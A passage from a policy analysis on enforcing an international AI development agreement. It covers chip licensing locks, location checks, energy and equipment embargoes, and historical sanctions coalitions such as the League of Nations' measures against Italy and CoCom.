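No AI chip on general sale needs continuing approval from an international authority to keep working, but several of the parts needed to make one exist. Advanced AI chips already run only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, and some can prove their identity to a distant computer. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

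Petrie thought manufacturers might add a basic lock to some existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. Based on public documents, he thought Nvidia's H100 seemed to have the features this needs, including protection against reinstalling older firmware. But a chip's owner has to install the update, and a government that plans to break an agreement won't do so. The agreement could require members to update their chips when they join and let inspectors check the result, but it couldn't do this after a member has expelled the inspectors.

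Many chips would remain outside the system. Some older ones lack the security features, smuggled chips belong to people who avoid inspectors, and Huawei's chips would have locks only if China agreed to include them. Because chips wear out slowly, unlocked ones will matter for a long time after manufacturers start fitting locks. Their share of the world's computing would shrink quickly while production grows, but that would do little to help an agreement with a fixed limit.

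An owner with physical possession may also defeat the lock. It can work in private for as long as it likes, and can accept ruining some chips while it learns. Petrie agrees that a lock made only of firmware is open to physical attack, though he thinks repeating the attack on thousands of chips could be expensive and unreliable. Cryptocurrency miners, with far less money and skill than a large state, have defeated a commercial limit. In 2021 Nvidia began limiting how well some of its gaming cards could mine, and about 15 months later miners had software that removed the limit entirely.

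A lock can be useful even if it eventually fails. If a defector needs six months to unlock enough chips for its project, the lock has added six months to its breakout time, which is more than most embargoes on new chips could achieve. But the defector may unlock them in secret before it breaks the agreement, and other states would then be counting on a delay that no longer exists.

### Checking where chips are

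Location checks are less ambitious and closer to use. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because the network may be busy.

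Such checks could help customs officers and inspectors notice missing shipments. They would not have stopped Speedmatrix from serving Alibaba, because the chips involved were reportedly in Malaysia, where they were supposed to be. The checks also do not switch chips off. In an AI agreement, they would mainly make the register of chips more reliable before a breach.

The best-known American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location and would oblige sellers to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. Congress had not made chip tracking compulsory by mid-November 2026, when ABC News still listed it among the proposals before the Senate. Nvidia had developed location software that data centre owners could choose to install on its newer chips.

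### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia opposes any requirement that its chips include a way to disable them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip it sold there. A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who discovered how to use one could shut down equipment worldwide. He also cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it, and customers did not want it.

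Supporters of location checks answer that finding a chip is different from disabling it, and the Chip Security Act would require only finding it. That is a good defense of the bill, but it doesn't help an agreement that depends on disabling chips.

The harm a stolen licensing key could do depends on the design. If thieves stole the key for revocation orders, they could turn off every connected chip that accepts those orders. If they stole the key for renewal licences, they could sign licences for a defector, but the key alone wouldn't let them stop anyone else's chips. To do that, they would have to keep the licensing body from issuing renewals until the existing budgets ran out, which would leave days or weeks to repair the damage. Manufacturers already hold keys for signing firmware, and a thief with one could do serious harm today. Renewal licences would therefore add less danger than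 the phrase "kill switch" suggests, provided that the budgets aren't too short.

Nvidia's commercial objection is harder to answer. Customers abroad may not want chips that a foreign body can shut off, and they could buy from Huawei instead. If American chips were the only ones with locks, the countries most likely to break the agreement would have the strongest reason to avoid them. A lock controlled by an American company would also be of little use if the United States broke the agreement. Licensing could cover both sides only if every major chipmaker, including China's, built it in and no single government could sign its own licences.

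## Cutting off electricity, fuel and power equipment

Every data centre already depends on electricity that somebody can switch off, while locks on AI chips are still only a design. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. They treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. A power cut needs no special hardware, so it stops old chips, smuggled chips and Huawei chips as well as new ones from Nvidia.

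Only the government that controls the territory can be sure of cutting off a company's data centre from the grid, which it can do within minutes. Short of an attack, foreign states can't disconnect a data centre that its own government wants to keep running. They can only refuse to sell that government fuel and power equipment, and one AI site needs very little of either. Withholding energy is therefore a strong way to enforce an agreement against a company, but against a state it is the weakest of the four supply cutoffs available.

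### Disconnecting a company

Large data centres usually keep diesel generators and enough fuel for a day or two, so a company that refuses to stop could keep training after the government cuts its grid connection. In two days, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization could perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is seven times the draft treaty's limit but only 7% of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run. To stop the company sooner, the government would also have to send the police. Some AI companies also generate their own electricity from gas, and to cut off their power the government would have to close the pipeline.

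Host governments could do the same to a foreign defector. If a defector state rents chips in Johor, Malaysia can turn them off without the defector's consent, much as Speedmatrix's landlords could. But an interrupted training run loses only the work done since its last saved copy, so the host has to keep the power off or remove the chips.

### How little electricity one site needs

An AI site draws about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts (MW) and one with 100,000 draws 100 MW. A site with 1.5 million, like Colossus 2, would draw 1,500 MW, though newer chips would need less because they do more work per watt. The table compares these loads with rounded figures for average electricity output in the mid-2020s.

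| Place | Average output | 100 MW as a share | 100 MW as a share if output halves | 1,500 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,150 GW | 0.009% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| United States | 500 GW | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Six Gulf monarchies | 95 GW | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Singapore | 6.5 GW | 1.5% | 3% | 23% |

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the 100 MW site would take 29 days and use about 70 gigawatt-hours. China generates that much in less than four minutes. China burns mostly its own coal, and the United States and the Gulf states export fuel, so a fuel embargo would be unlikely to halve electricity output in any of them.

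Singapore is much more exposed, because it generates about 95% of its electricity from imported gas. If every supplier refused to sell it gas, the remaining 5% would still average about 325 MW, and the AI site would need almost a third of that. The government could supply the site only by cutting power to homes and hospitals, which might be enough to make it give up. But it could also run the site on diesel, using roughly 600,000 litres a day. The whole 29-day run would need about 15,000 tonnes, which fits in one small tanker, so a fuel embargo would have to be almost perfect to stop it.

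A fuel embargo against a state is mostly punishment, even if those imposing it intend it as denial. The government decides who goes without fuel, and it will probably cut off almost everyone else before the AI project.

### Turbines, transformers and generators

Power equipment is harder to replace than fuel. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy control more than 70% of gas turbine production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. Their home countries, Germany, the United States and Japan, could therefore stop most deliveries if they acted together. Germany is not among the five suppliers in Belfield's chip agreement, so it would have to join for a turbine embargo to work.

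Buyers already wait years for gas turbines. A Mitsubishi Power executive put delivery times at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Order books support this claim, which matters because manufacturers like to advertise how busy they are. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in August 2026 and was scheduling deliveries for 2031, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts on order, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts in large turbines alone.

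The long queue for power equipment makes an embargo less useful, because a defector that placed its first order after breaking the agreement would wait until about 2031 even without one. Suppliers could do more harm by cancelling an order that was about to arrive at a half-built site. Even then, the government could connect the site to existing power stations and leave other customers with less electricity.

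It could also try to get a turbine from somebody else. A 100 MW site needs less than 0.05% of the capacity on order from those three companies. At Energy Central's price of nearly $2,800 per kilowatt for new gas plants, a plant that size would cost about $280 million. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers willingly pay extra for faster delivery. Evasion has worked before. In 2017 Siemens said that four turbines it had sold for a power station in southern Russia had ended up in Crimea, despite European Union sanctions.

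Large transformers, which lower the voltage of transmission lines to a level a site can use, are also scarce. In 2025 American buyers commonly waited two years or more for one. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and South Korean firms such as Hyosung are major suppliers. But China has a large transformer industry of its own, so it would be hard to deny transformers to China or to anyone it was willing to supply.

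Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce make many of the biggest backup generators, and buyers often wait a year or more for one. But a defector could manage without backup generators, because a power failure only interrupts a training run, while it is expensive for a company serving customers around the clock.

An equipment embargo would do little to a data centre that is already running. Transformers last for decades. Gas turbines need regular servicing and spare parts, so a country that relied on foreign engineers would lose generating capacity over the years, but not within the weeks or months a training run takes. The embargo is useful mainly for keeping a defector from building many more large sites.

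### Why the League of Nations never embargoed oil

The best-known proposal to stop a government by cutting off its fuel was never carried out. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, imposed sanctions from November 18. They banned arms sales, loans, imports from Italy and the export of some war materials, but not oil. Italy produced only about 7% of its crude oil that year, according to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, so oil seemed the obvious thing to withhold.

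The League's main practical difficulty was that the United States was not a member. A committee of experts reported in February 1936 that an embargo by League members alone would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy, but that it would work if the United States also limited its exports to their pre-1935 level. Banning the transport of oil would not help, according to *The Oil Sanctions*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, because Italy had enough tankers to collect all the oil it needed from America.

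The United States had not been a big supplier of every fuel. In the year to June 1935, it provided no more than 12% of Italy's petrol imports in any month. But its importance depended on how much more it could sell. An AI agreement should likewise judge outsiders by how much they could supply, because a country that sells a defector few chips now may be able to sell it many more later.

Evidence about what American companies would have done is contradictory. Italy's trade minister, Felice Guarneri, recalled that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep supplying the country despite any embargo. A British member of parliament claimed in a debate recorded in Hansard that American oil companies had been ready to cooperate until Britain seemed to waver. Both men had reasons to tell the story that way. The Spectator's *The Oil Sanctions Report* argued at the time that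 the League should act first, because the United States could hardly take a step that League members were refusing to take.

Britain and France also had reasons to hesitate, since they wanted Italy's help against Nazi Germany and feared a war. Long (1936), the American ambassador in Rome, reported an Italian spokesman's warning that cutting off oil would move sanctions "from the economic to the military sphere." The threat was plausible, and Japan did go to war after losing its American oil in 1941. Many officials also expected the fighting in Ethiopia to last more than a year, so there seemed to be time to start with mild measures and tighten them later.

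Britain came to support oil sanctions against Italy too late. The British Cabinet had approved them in principle in October 1935, but it did not decide to support a League proposal until late February 1936. According to *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (1936), Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told diplomats a few days later that the British had until recently thought Italy could not win. They still hoped to avoid taking the lead, and Eden did not know what France would do. Eden made the proposal on March 2, but Ristuccia says that opposition in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland on March 7, and the Italian army entered Ethiopia's capital on May 5.

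The experts thought even a universal embargo would need three to three and a half months to become fully effective. If the League had included oil in its first sanctions, Italy would have felt the full effect around the beginning of March. An embargo adopted on March 2 would have taken until June, after Ethiopia's capital had fallen. In terms of the timing test for AI, the League spent months deciding and would then have had to wait months more for the cut-off to work.

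Italy might have withstood the embargo anyway by using its stock of oil. The experts estimated that the country had at least 700,000 tonnes, little more than three months' supply for all its needs. But the war in Ethiopia used only 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month, so the army could have fought for almost two years if it had been given priority. This makes it hard to believe Mussolini's reported remark to Hitler in 1938 that such sanctions would have forced a retreat from Ethiopia within a week.

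Ristuccia's estimates for coal show how a government can shift a shortage onto civilians. If League members had refused to sell coal but Germany had kept its deliveries at their actual level, Italy would have been 22% short over eight months. Industry needed only 6.4 of the 8.6 million tonnes still available, so most of the cut could have fallen on heating. Mussolini had already stopped new building in August 1935 to save materials. A government could presumably cut civilian heating in the same way to keep a data centre running.

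An embargo might still have hurt the Italian economy badly. Ristuccia calculated that the effect of a crude oil embargo depended on what the United States counted as a normal peacetime supply. If it sold Italy the average monthly amount from before the crisis, about 2,000 tonnes, industrial output would have fallen by 80%. If it sold as much as in the busiest month, about 11,400 tonnes, Italy could have kept output almost steady by raising the price of oil. The published version of the study, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), rates the League's chances higher. It finds that an embargo that also covered fuel oil and oil residues could have succeeded if American exports of each product had stayed at peacetime levels. Since the army had fuel in store, a successful embargo would probably have worked by damaging Italian industry. That could have persuaded Mussolini to stop the invasion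 but would not have made it impossible.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026, the war with Iran caused a large supply shock for chipmakers that had no part in it. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium, which companies extract from natural gas. Early in the war, Iranian strikes damaged a gas facility there, and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to shipping. Seven months later there was still a worldwide helium shortage, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Chip factories use helium to carry heat away during production, and a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon, a possible substitute, might cost 10,000 times as much.

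Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). But the shortage seems to have raised costs and changed suppliers without stopping the factories. Early in the war, South Korea's SK Hynix said it had enough stock, varied suppliers and "almost no chance" of being affected. In November a chemist told Marketplace she had not heard of any companies shutting their plants.

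Neither statement is strong evidence, because SK Hynix had customers to reassure and the chemist does not monitor chip factories. A long stoppage at SK Hynix or TSMC would still have been hard to miss, but smaller cuts in output would be much easier to overlook.

Chipmakers probably coped because helium makes up little of the cost of their very valuable products, so they can outbid most other buyers. Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, Nippon Sanso, announced price rises averaging more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). A leading chip factory can pay that more easily than a hospital that needs liquid helium for its MRI scanner. Smaller chipmakers were also less able to cope. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

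The loss of Qatari gas was potentially more dangerous for Taiwan than the loss of helium. Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas, which arrives by ship, and can store less than two weeks' supply. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity. It is less clear how much the disruption strained the power supply to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, but both governments would have had good reason to protect the factories and ask other users to cut back.

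Restricting fuel shipments to stop an AI project could do similar damage. Oil and gas trade on world markets, so blocking a big exporter or a busy strait raises prices for everyone, including the countries whose chip factories the coalition relies on. The defector's data centre would also be one of the last places to lose power.

Shortages also spread when countries outside a dispute restrict exports to protect their own supply. China temporarily blocked helium exports in July, according to ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026). By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and other noble gases from the United States than from any other country, as Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. These purchases kept the gas coming but left three of the five states in Belfield's chip agreement dependent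 on a fourth, the United States.

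## Whether the supplier states would hold together

Members of the League of Nations could have refused to sell Italy oil in 1935, but the United States, which was not a member, could have sold Italy all it needed. An embargo on AI chips could fail in the same way, because it works only if nearly every supplier takes part, and each supplier has something to gain by staying out.

### Why the last few suppliers matter most

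Economists have a standard model of a buyer who can switch between suppliers, known as the constant-elasticity model. Each supplier sells a slightly different variety of the same input, and the buyer gets the most for its money by combining them. A number s, which must be greater than 1, measures how easily the varieties replace one another. If n varieties all sell at price p, one unit of usable input costs

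p × n<sup>−1/(s − 1)</sup>

When suppliers with a share w of the market refuse to sell, (1 − w)n varieties remain. Dividing the new cost by the old one gives the factor by which the buyer's cost rises:

(1 − w)<sup>−1/(s − 1)</sup>

| Share of suppliers refusing | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

With s = 2, the buyer's cost doubles when half the suppliers refuse to sell. It also doubles when the share refusing rises from 98% to 99%, going from 50 times the original cost to 100 times. At $40,000 each, 100,000 AI chips normally cost $4 billion. If 90% of suppliers refused, the chips would cost $40 billion, which a great power could probably find. Hardly any government could find the $400 billion needed for one project if 99% refused.

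In the model, the remaining suppliers keep their old prices and can make as much as the buyer wants. A small chipmaker can't suddenly sell a hundred times as many chips, so a real cut-off would probably hurt more at first than it does in the model.

The formula also applies only to products that can replace each other. A fab can't make up for a missing EUV machine by buying more etching tools, so the Netherlands, the only source of EUV machines, could cut off that stage by itself. A coalition therefore needs nearly all the suppliers of one essential product to agree, but it doesn't need to control every stage of the supply chain.

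The model's biggest omission is how buyers and suppliers adapt over time. A buyer redesigns its products around whatever it can still get, which raises s. If s rose from 2 to 5, refusal by 99% of suppliers would multiply the buyer's cost by about 3 instead of 100. New suppliers also appear, often in the target country itself. If they raised the available share from 1% to 10%, the factor would fall from 100 to 10 even if s stayed at 2.

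### What a supplier gains by selling

The same model shows why an embargo becomes harder to maintain as more suppliers join. If the buyer's budget stays the same, the remaining suppliers divide the whole budget among themselves. When 90% of suppliers refuse to sell, each of the others sells ten times as much as before, and when 99% refuse, each sells a hundred times as much. They could also raise their prices.

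For some companies the lost sales are already very large. The chairman of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said the company could not recover from giving up the Chinese market, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for today. Companies have reason to exaggerate such losses, but the governments of South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Germany will take the warnings seriously because China is their largest trading partner.

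A supplier may also hope that the others will enforce the embargo without it. A country with 1% of the market can say that its sales make no difference, which is nearly true when many others are still selling. With s = 2, increasing the share that refuses from 60% to 61% raises the buyer's cost factor only from 2.5 to 2.6. But if every other supplier of a substitute refuses to sell, that country's sales may be all that keeps the project going.

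Supplier states will find it harder to hold together if they suspect that others are already selling. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, which the Western allies had agreed not to sell. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The machines that Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company then supplied helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. France defended its own sales partly by arguing that the controls "did not work very well".

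A supplier may also doubt that the target has broken the agreement. Suppose a cut-off would cost a supplier state $10 billion in sales. The state thinks there is a 50% chance that the accusation is true, and that if it is, refusing to sell would lower the forbidden project's chance of success by one percentage point. Refusing is worth the lost sales only if the state expects a successful project to do it more than $2 trillion of damage, roughly a year of South Korea's economic output. If refusing would instead lower the chance of success by 20 points, the threshold falls to $100 billion. States at a chokepoint therefore have the strongest reason to refuse, though they also have the most sales to lose.

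Better evidence would raise the 50%, which is one reason for an agreement to have its own inspectors. If the evidence came only from American intelligence, a government that remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 might want to wait.

### Waiting for the slowest government

Even governments that intend to refuse need time to decide. Suppose each of the five supplier states in Belfield's chip agreement takes ten days on average to decide, with the same chance of deciding each day until it does. A rule that requires all five to agree means waiting for the slowest, which takes 23 days on average. A rule that requires four takes 13 days. A committee of seventeen that required unanimity would take 34 days, longer than the 29 days in which 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

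These governments would also influence each other, and some might never agree. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed banning Russian oil, and Hungary used its veto to hold out for better terms. The European Union adopted the ban a month later, but it exempted oil arriving by pipeline and allowed six months or more to phase out most other imports.

Majority voting is faster than requiring unanimity, but it works only if the outvoted state complies. If the Netherlands voted against a cut-off and kept selling EUV machines, the other four votes would do little to stop those sales, although American law might still apply to some of the parts. An agreement would have to oblige members in advance to carry out decisions they opposed.

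Supplier states that act separately can leave gaps between their controls. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but Japan's matching rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Lind and Mastanduno say Chinese firms used such gaps to stockpile machines, chips and chemicals.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock protects an accused member. It would be faster to suspend sales as soon as inspectors report a serious breach and let members vote afterwards on whether to resume.

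### How often sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott made the best-known count of sanctions, covering 115 cases since 1914 in the 1990 edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 both for how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted and for how much the sanctions had contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which gave 40 successes, or 35%.

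In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4% of the 115 cases. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to military force, found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and could not decide about three. Pape was asking a stricter question, whether sanctions can achieve major political goals without force. He also did not recheck the 75 failures, so his recount could only lower the number of successes.

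The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counted 204 attempts at sanctions, of which 34% succeeded. Sanctions seeking modest policy changes succeeded 51% of the time, while those meant to stop a military adventure succeeded only 21%. Demanding that a state give up an AI project that might decide the balance of power is closer to the second aim than the first.

These figures mostly describe attempts to change a government's policy, not to deny it a capability. An embargo that halves a defector's chip supply may be very useful even if its leaders never give in, but Pape's method would count it as a failure. The closest category in the 2007 edition is sanctions meant to impair a target's military potential, which succeeded in only 9 of 29 attempts (31%). The sample is small, though, and it is hard to judge how strong a military would otherwise have become.

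Newer datasets are much larger. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that governments never carried out. In the first release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covered 729 cases from 1950 to 2016, the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

In 2009, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a larger dataset on threats and sanctions and found that sanctions by many countries worked more often than sanctions by one, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. Daniel Drezner had previously attributed the earlier results to coalition members who promised to cooperate and then backed out, which they did less often if an international organisation supported the sanctions. His finding is good evidence for giving a chip embargo a standing body, even one with no power to punish anyone.

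### CoCom's forty-five years

The longest attempt to deny technology to a great power was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and eventually Japan and Australia agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom met regularly in Paris but never had a treaty, because some governments preferred not to publicize that they were taking part.

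Two estimates of its effect are hard to reconcile, though both came from people who favoured strict controls. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet spying and illicit purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

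CoCom's effect is also hard to separate from the failings of the Soviet economy. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but could not spread it through its industries, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. If they are right, the West would have kept much of its lead without an embargo.

CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when its members kept their list of restricted exports short. In the 1970s they granted each other thousands of exceptions a year. One exception let an American firm sell the Soviet Union grinding machines for precision ball bearings, and the machines probably improved Soviet missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

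The United States also tried to use the controls for other purposes, such as punishing the Soviet Union for martial law in Poland in 1981. It extended its restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies, and European governments told those companies to ignore them. The embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union, and Washington dropped the restrictions in 1982. American law reaches further into the chip industry than it did into pipelines, but allies may similarly defy a government that uses it to force them into an embargo they oppose.

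Lind and Mastanduno think a coalition against China would be harder to hold together than CoCom was. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10% of CoCom members' total trade, and the Soviet army threatened most of them directly. The Netherlands faces no such threat from China, and a former American official told them the Dutch had agreed to limit equipment sales only "under significant duress". They advise against creating a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides.

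They are convincing about the strain on alliances but less so about the results of the controls. They treat China's advances as a sign that the controls may be speeding up its progress, yet in 2026 Chinese designers account for only about 3% of the world's new AI computing capacity. Choosing sides would also mean something different if China had signed an AI agreement, because South Korea would then be enforcing rules that China had accepted.

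### Nuclear suppliers after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days. The United States kept sending fuel to an Indian power station for several more years, and when it stopped, France took over.

The test also led seven supplier states to begin meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. The Soviet Union was a founding member because, like the United States, it did not want more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. The group is a more hopeful precedent than CoCom for an agreement that includes both the United States and China.

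But the group acted slowly. It published its first guidelines in 1978, but until 1992 it did not require buyers in major sales to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. It also added controls on dual-use equipment in 1992, long after Pakistan had bought parts for uranium centrifuges from European companies. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

The embargo hurt India's power stations. By 2008 a uranium shortage had many of its reactors running at about half capacity. But a weapons programme needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so India could protect its weapons work, which the suppliers most wanted to stop. A government could similarly keep one data centre running through a power shortage.

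In September 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. India accepted inspections at its civilian reactors but kept its weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington wanted a closer partnership with India, and some American companies hoped to sell it reactors. A state thinking of breaking an AI agreement could reasonably conclude that suppliers will eventually lift their restrictions on an important customer.

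### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the nearest thing today to a coalition of AI suppliers. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other goods that AI depends on. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as an attempt to build an economic order that puts less emphasis on restricting access to advanced AI than the Biden administration did. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said in June that governments should not approach AI mainly through "the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

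On November 15, 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies from unauthorised transfer and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. But the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions and creates no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Any measures depend on later decisions by each government.

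Only three of Belfield's five supplier states signed. The Netherlands is not among the ten signatories, though it had joined Pax Silica by June after first choosing to remain an outside partner. Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, did not sign either. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China objects when Taiwan signs international agreements, so any chip treaty would need a special arrangement for it.

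The declaration does not mention China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The accusation is overstated, since the declaration blocks nothing, but it suggests how China might see any later embargo by the same group.

Pax Silica could still become useful. The State Department has invited bids for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million for a single award. Such a system might help a coalition detect diverted chips. But as of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. The working groups could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify a cut-off, but no signatory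 has promised to impose one.

### American reversals on selling chips to China

The United States would have to lead almost any chip embargo, but its policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Three months later it allowed sales again, and soon afterwards it asked for 15% of the revenue (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the ban had been "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China (Export Compliance Daily 2025). A month before that remark, he had denied to Congress that the talks involved a quid pro quo.

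In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out in January. Under it, officials review licence applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

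One argument for selling chips to China was that if Chinese companies keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei has fewer customers to help it improve. When the H20 sales resumed, Rhodium Group pointed out that this plan clashed with China's own aim of ending its dependence on American technology.

China did hold back the purchases. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. The same month, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting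 chips abroad.

The reversals make it harder for the United States to ask allies for sacrifices. A Dutch or Japanese minister who tells a company to give up Chinese customers has to explain why Nvidia could sell to them for a fee, and might well expect American policy to change again. Toshiba drew a similar conclusion from the French sales. But the reversals don't prove that the United States would abandon an AI agreement, because China had broken no promise to limit its AI and American officials were free to trade one commercial interest for another.

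A treaty could make reversals harder by requiring a supplier to get the others' consent before it resumes sales to a defector. But American law would have to bind the president to that requirement, and at present an administration can change its export rules without asking Congress or its allies.

Restoring a control also doesn't recover the chips sold in the meantime. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, which would be 60,000 chips at about $40,000 each. The same article cites a Reuters report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval, which seems high compared with Nvidia's sales. But an H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so even 60,000 of them could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about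 seven weeks.

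## Retaliation, war and whether denial can do without force

A government that loses its supply of chips can retaliate by withholding goods that the suppliers need. China held back rare earths in 2025, and the United States twice gave up some of its own export controls to restore the supply.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in strong magnets, lasers and many other products. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Within weeks carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week in May. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China at the end of that month, but lifted the restriction in early July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth shipments.

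In October 2025 China went much further. The new measures also covered lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). One measure, which closely resembled the American *de minimis* rule, would have required a Chinese licence for a product made anywhere if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of its value. The usual American limit is 25%. A $50 million chipmaking machine containing $50,000 of those rare earths would have reached the Chinese limit.

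China announced this ten days after the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. In November, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each government suspended its new rules for a year. China has since extended its pause to January 10, 2027, but the pause never covered the licences it introduced in April 2025. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until January 27, although American military buyers still can't get these metals, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

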